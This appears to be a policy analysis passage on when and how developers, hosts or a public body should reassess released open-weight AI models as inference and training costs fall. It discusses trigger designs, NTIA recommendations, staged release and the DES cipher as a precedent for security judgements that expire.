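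The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open-weight models in 2024. The *Policy Approaches* section of its report lists the cost to companies, especially smaller ones, as a drawback of monitoring.

The time and money needed for a reassessment depend on how thorough it is. Comparing current prices with those at release takes a few days. Testing one compressed copy costs about $280 in tokens, so testing ten costs about $2,800, plus staff time. Repeating OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning with the full budget of its simulated attacker would cost at least $1 million, which many small developers couldn't afford.

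Few small developers would need to reassess their models. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to models near the frontier in risky fields, and suggest simplified evaluation for models well below it. Capability is a better basis for an exemption than company size, since a small company can publish a dangerous model. If a small developer publishes one and can't pay for the tests, a public institute can run them, because anyone can download the weights.

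### Whether a duty discourages openness

The opinion article in AI Frontiers argues that export controls, licensing and uncertain liability favour closed developers, who control how people use their models and can comply more easily. It also objects to legal thresholds that suddenly impose heavy obligations on open developers who cross them. But it accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision, and says there are few compelling objections to that much transparency.

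A duty to reassess a released model and publish the result is closer to the transparency the article accepts than to the restrictions it opposes. But the result may create liability, because a developer that finds its model helps novices make a weapon has produced evidence that someone could use against it in court. The developer may respond by testing less rigorously or by keeping its next model closed. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by stating that an honest reassessment is not an admission of fault, or by assigning the testing to someone else.

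In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) agrees that cheaper models make governance more urgent, but warns that restricting access without offering a governed alternative pushes people towards places with less oversight. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited AI tools. The survey covered public tools in offices, so it is weak evidence of how attackers or model developers would respond to a reassessment duty.

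No one knows how much a duty to reassess would discourage open releases. Its effect would be hard to isolate because companies also withhold models for reasons unrelated to reassessment. By August 2025, for example, Meta had already cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

### What a developer can check without seeing users

OpenAI cannot see who runs private copies of gpt-oss-120b, but most of a cost reassessment doesn't require that knowledge. Hosts publish their prices, anyone can measure their speed, and repositories list compressed copies that evaluators can download and test.

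The number of people misusing the model is much harder to find. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as warnings shared between companies and abuse of comparable closed models, which OpenAI can observe on its own service. A developer can learn from this evidence what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common each kind is among private users. A law could therefore reasonably require a developer to track the conditions its release depended on, but not to report everything people do with the model.

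### Choosing a trigger

A reassessment trigger is a condition, such as a date or a price, that obliges someone to examine a released model's risks again. The table shows how several trigger designs perform on gpt-oss-120b's record from August 2025 to November 2026.

| Trigger | When it would have fired | Would a review have been useful? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months after release | August 2026 | Somewhat. It would have found newer open models ahead in hacking and the biology comparison still missing. |
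| Cheapest price falls threefold | By May 2026 | Barely. The only attack that became affordable needs an ability the model lacked in OpenAI's tests. |
| Cheapest price falls tenfold | Not yet | Probably. Large code searches and long fraudulent conversations would come within reach of poorer groups. |
| Model runs on one consumer machine | On release day, on a desktop with 128 gigabytes of shared memory | Yes, but the question belonged in the original assessment. |
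| Model fits on one 32-gigabyte gaming card | When somebody first made a 2-bit copy | Only if tests showed that the copy still worked well. |
| Copy on such a card keeps nine-tenths of the hazard scores | Not on published evidence | Yes. It would undermine an assumption behind the release. |
| Serious incident traced to the model | No public case | Yes, but only after the harm. |
| Serious incident involving any open AI system | By August 2026 | Yes for open models as a group, but hardly for this one. |

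The price of gpt-oss-120b has fallen by a factor of about 2.3 a year so far. At that pace, the total fall would reach tenfold in spring 2028, but it may take longer because most of the fall came early.

Incidents are a weak trigger for reassessing open models because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report doesn't name the underlying model, so no particular developer would have known to reassess its model.

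Hardware thresholds suit larger models better. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at 4.25 bits each it takes up about 400 gigabytes and needs six 80-gigabyte processors, or about $150,000 of hardware. Within weeks of announcing it, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and would need three of those processors. A threshold set at half the original hardware would have triggered a reassessment almost immediately, and the reviewer would have asked whether Flash kept GLM-5.3's hacking skills.

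A combination works better than any of these alone. The reviewer could do a short check each year using public data, and run full tests only after a tenfold fall in price, a successful test of a copy on much cheaper hardware, or an incident traced to the model. Under this rule, gpt-oss-120b would have had one short check, in August 2026, and no full tests. The most useful thing the reviewer could have done in that check was order the missing biology comparison.

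#### False alarms and gaming

Whether reassessment is triggered can depend on which price is used. A trigger set at a threefold fall in price would have been met in October 2025 if it relied on Nvidia's claim that software had cut the cost of gpt-oss tokens by four-fifths, and by May 2026 if it used OpenRouter's listed price. It would still not have been met by November 2026 if it used the average price OpenRouter's customers paid, which had fallen only by a factor of 1.6.

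If a tenfold fall in the price of running a model triggers a review, anyone who benefits from an early or late one could manipulate the price. A competitor could pay one small host to offer the model almost free for a week and force the developer into an expensive review. A developer could arrange a very low launch price, so that a tenfold fall becomes almost impossible. The rule should therefore set the baseline independently of the developer and use the median price over perhaps three months from several hosts that serve the model accurately at a stated speed.

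Hardware triggers also need a minimum speed. A computer can run a model larger than its memory by reading the weights from disk for every token, but so slowly that few people could use it. The rule should also stop the developer from choosing which compressed copy to test, since a badly made copy would lose more ability than a good one and make the model look safer than it is.

Some false alarms are worth accepting. A short check that costs $15,000 and has a 1 percent chance of changing a decision is worth running if the better decision would prevent more than $1.5 million of harm. For a $1 million review with the same chance, the better decision would have to prevent more than $100 million of harm, so the review needs a stricter trigger.

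### Who should hold the duty

OpenAI is best placed to repeat its own study because it has the private tests, the training tools that produced the altered copy and the biology thresholds that it didn't share with METR. But it has an interest in confirming its earlier judgement. In Commey's model, a private developer counts only part of the harm its release causes, so its choices may not be the best ones for society. Developers also close down or move on to other work, and some are outside the jurisdiction of the governments that would enforce the duty.

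Large hosts are suited to reporting and enforcement because they know the price of each model and how many tokens they process, and they can cut off customers. However, they have no special knowledge of biological weapons and can't see copies that people run privately. Strict duties on the largest hosts could also send abusive customers to smaller ones.

A public institute can test a model without needing the developer's cooperation. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model, shows that an institute can do this within weeks. An institute can also work with secret information about threats. But its budget and priorities depend on the government of the day.

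For addressing deliberate misuse, the best arrangement would be a body that monitors all open models together. It could keep one record of what someone could do with open models on a given budget, and update the whole record whenever a new model is released or prices fall. Özcan and colleagues point to a precedent in chemistry, where the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a scientific board that routinely evaluates how new technologies affect the treaties. This shows that a standing review is possible, but in chemistry there was already a treaty and an organisation to receive the advice.

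The duties can be divided among the developer, large hosts and the monitoring body. At release, the developer would give the monitoring body its tests, its thresholds and a list of its cost assumptions. Large hosts would report prices and total use. The body would watch for triggers and do the testing, using a public institute's staff. The developer would still have to correct its own published claims and take the results into account in its next release.

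#### NTIA's proposal and what followed

In its 2024 *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the US government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds, and act when the risks sufficiently outweigh the benefits. For each risk, the government would keep at least one early-warning indicator, a threshold for it, and a list of possible responses. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later.

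The proposal treats the best closed models as a preview of future open ones. NTIA calls the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway", and restrictions work best in this period, before a capability appears in an open model. A fall in running cost provides no such period because the capability is already public. NTIA's ten factors for deciding which models need monitoring include size, training computation and adoption, but not running cost.

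NTIA recognised that fixed technical limits go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the 70B model was large enough to meet the government's size definition. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* gives the falling number of parameters needed for a given ability as one reason for continued monitoring.

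NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to carry out its plan. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind NTIA's report (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the previous administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". No agency appears to have published the indicators and thresholds that NTIA recommended.

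In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the testing framework the White House showed companies on 4 August left out American open-weight models, although a jump in their capabilities could bring them in later. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) also reports the exemption. Nine days later, the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret in September.

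That review takes place before release, so it would miss a later fall in running cost even if it covered open weights. CAISI's tests of released models are closer to what NTIA wanted, but they don't track how an old model's running cost changes.

### Assessing at release for later costs

A developer could avoid much of this machinery by asking, before release, whether the risk would still be acceptable at the prices it expects later. If running cost falls threefold a year, a three-year horizon means assuming inference 27 times cheaper. The assumed rate matters more as the horizon lengthens:

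| Yearly fall in running cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2.3 times (gpt-oss-120b so far) | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 times | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest after one year and 37 times the lowest after three years. A forecast can therefore support a safety margin for a year or two, but forecasts beyond that are close to guesswork.

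Testing for cheaper inference is affordable on short tasks. OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times, and 27 times as many runs would be 432. At the illustrative $0.43 per attempt, that comes to $186 per challenge, or $18,600 for a set of 100. Those extra runs would also have let OpenAI measure its figure of 367 attempts instead of extrapolating it.

It costs far more to test what attackers could do with cheaper training, because the evaluator has to pay today's price for training that an attacker could buy later for less. OpenAI's study already gives some idea of what poorer attackers will be able to do later, because it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. If training also became 27 times cheaper, an attacker with $37,000 to $370,000 could do what OpenAI's attacker could do in 2025.

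Price forecasts also don't account for other changes. Better agent software can make an old model more capable, and a new rounding method for model weights can make a small copy usable. Alternative models improve too, so a developer that assumes much cheaper attacks in three years but compares its model only with today's rivals will overstate the risk its release adds, and may withhold the model for no good reason.

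A developer can rely less on forecasts by working out the price at which its verdict would change. For large code searches with gpt-oss-120b, a tenfold fall in price would bring the cost within a small criminal group's budget. That would take 2.1 years if the price fell threefold each year, and 5.7 years if it fell 1.5-fold. The developer doesn't have to know which rate is right if it publishes the tenfold figure and somebody watches the price.

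#### What staged release can add

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop if it finds a problem. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It had scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws.

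OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests the alarm may be exaggerated, since Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on ExploitBench. But K3's failure is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark and later produced working Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's tests.

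Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers get a comparable model and before the weights come out. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* a year, attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the early-access period lasts *τ* years. Assuming constant rates, as Commey does, the chance that defenders finish first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

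Commey's baseline for *λ* is 0.95, so skilled attackers need about a year on average. With a two-week period, defenders who need two weeks on average finish first 62 percent of the time. Those who need a month finish first 36 percent of the time, and those who need three months do so 14 percent of the time. Extending the period to three months would raise the figure for defenders who need a month to 89 percent. Commey's rates are illustrative, but two weeks is clearly short for an organisation that takes months to install updates.

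Two weeks is also far too short to observe a fall in running cost. If the cost falls threefold each year, it drops by only 4 percent in that time. The developer can still use the hosted stage to gather evidence for a later reassessment by measuring how many tokens each successful attack takes and how often users try to misuse the model.

#### Expiry dates in cryptography

Cryptographers have long made security judgements that become outdated as computing gets cheaper. A cipher with an *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible keys, and an attacker with enough computing power can find the right one by trying them all. The US government adopted the DES cipher in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million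 machine that would need three and a half hours on average. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

The cipher stayed the same over those 21 years, but attacking it became cheaper. An eavesdropper who had kept a copy of an old message could read it once searching for the key became affordable. The sender couldn't recall that copy, just as OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss-120b.

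DES also shows that scheduled reviews are not enough. The US standard called for a review every five years, and the government reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993, even though Wiener had presented his design a few months before the 1993 decision. It approved DES again in 1999, mainly for older systems, and withdrew it only in 2005. A rule tied to the price of breaking a key would have made it harder for the reviewers to wait.

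Later guidance ties key length to time. In 1996 a group of cryptographers that included Diffie and Wiener recommended at least 75 bits for new systems and 90 bits for information that must stay secret for 20 years. They allowed for computing costs to halve every 18 months, and each halving cancels the protection added by one bit of key length. US government guidance now gives dates after which particular key strengths are no longer acceptable.

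AI developers can copy cryptography's expiry dates more easily than its safety margins. A 27-fold fall in cost cancels fewer than five bits of security, so a cryptographer can offset it with a slightly longer key. A developer has no comparably easy way to make published weights safer. Cryptographers can also calculate the cost of searching for a key exactly, whereas the cost of a successful attack with a language model depends on the target, the attacker's skill and the chance of getting caught.

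OpenAI could have written that its assessment of gpt-oss-120b would hold until August 2027 unless the median hosted price fell to a tenth of its launch level or a copy that could run on a 32-gigabyte graphics card scored at least 90% as high as the original on hazard tests. Outsiders could have checked the price, but to check the scores, they would have needed OpenAI's private tests or public substitutes.
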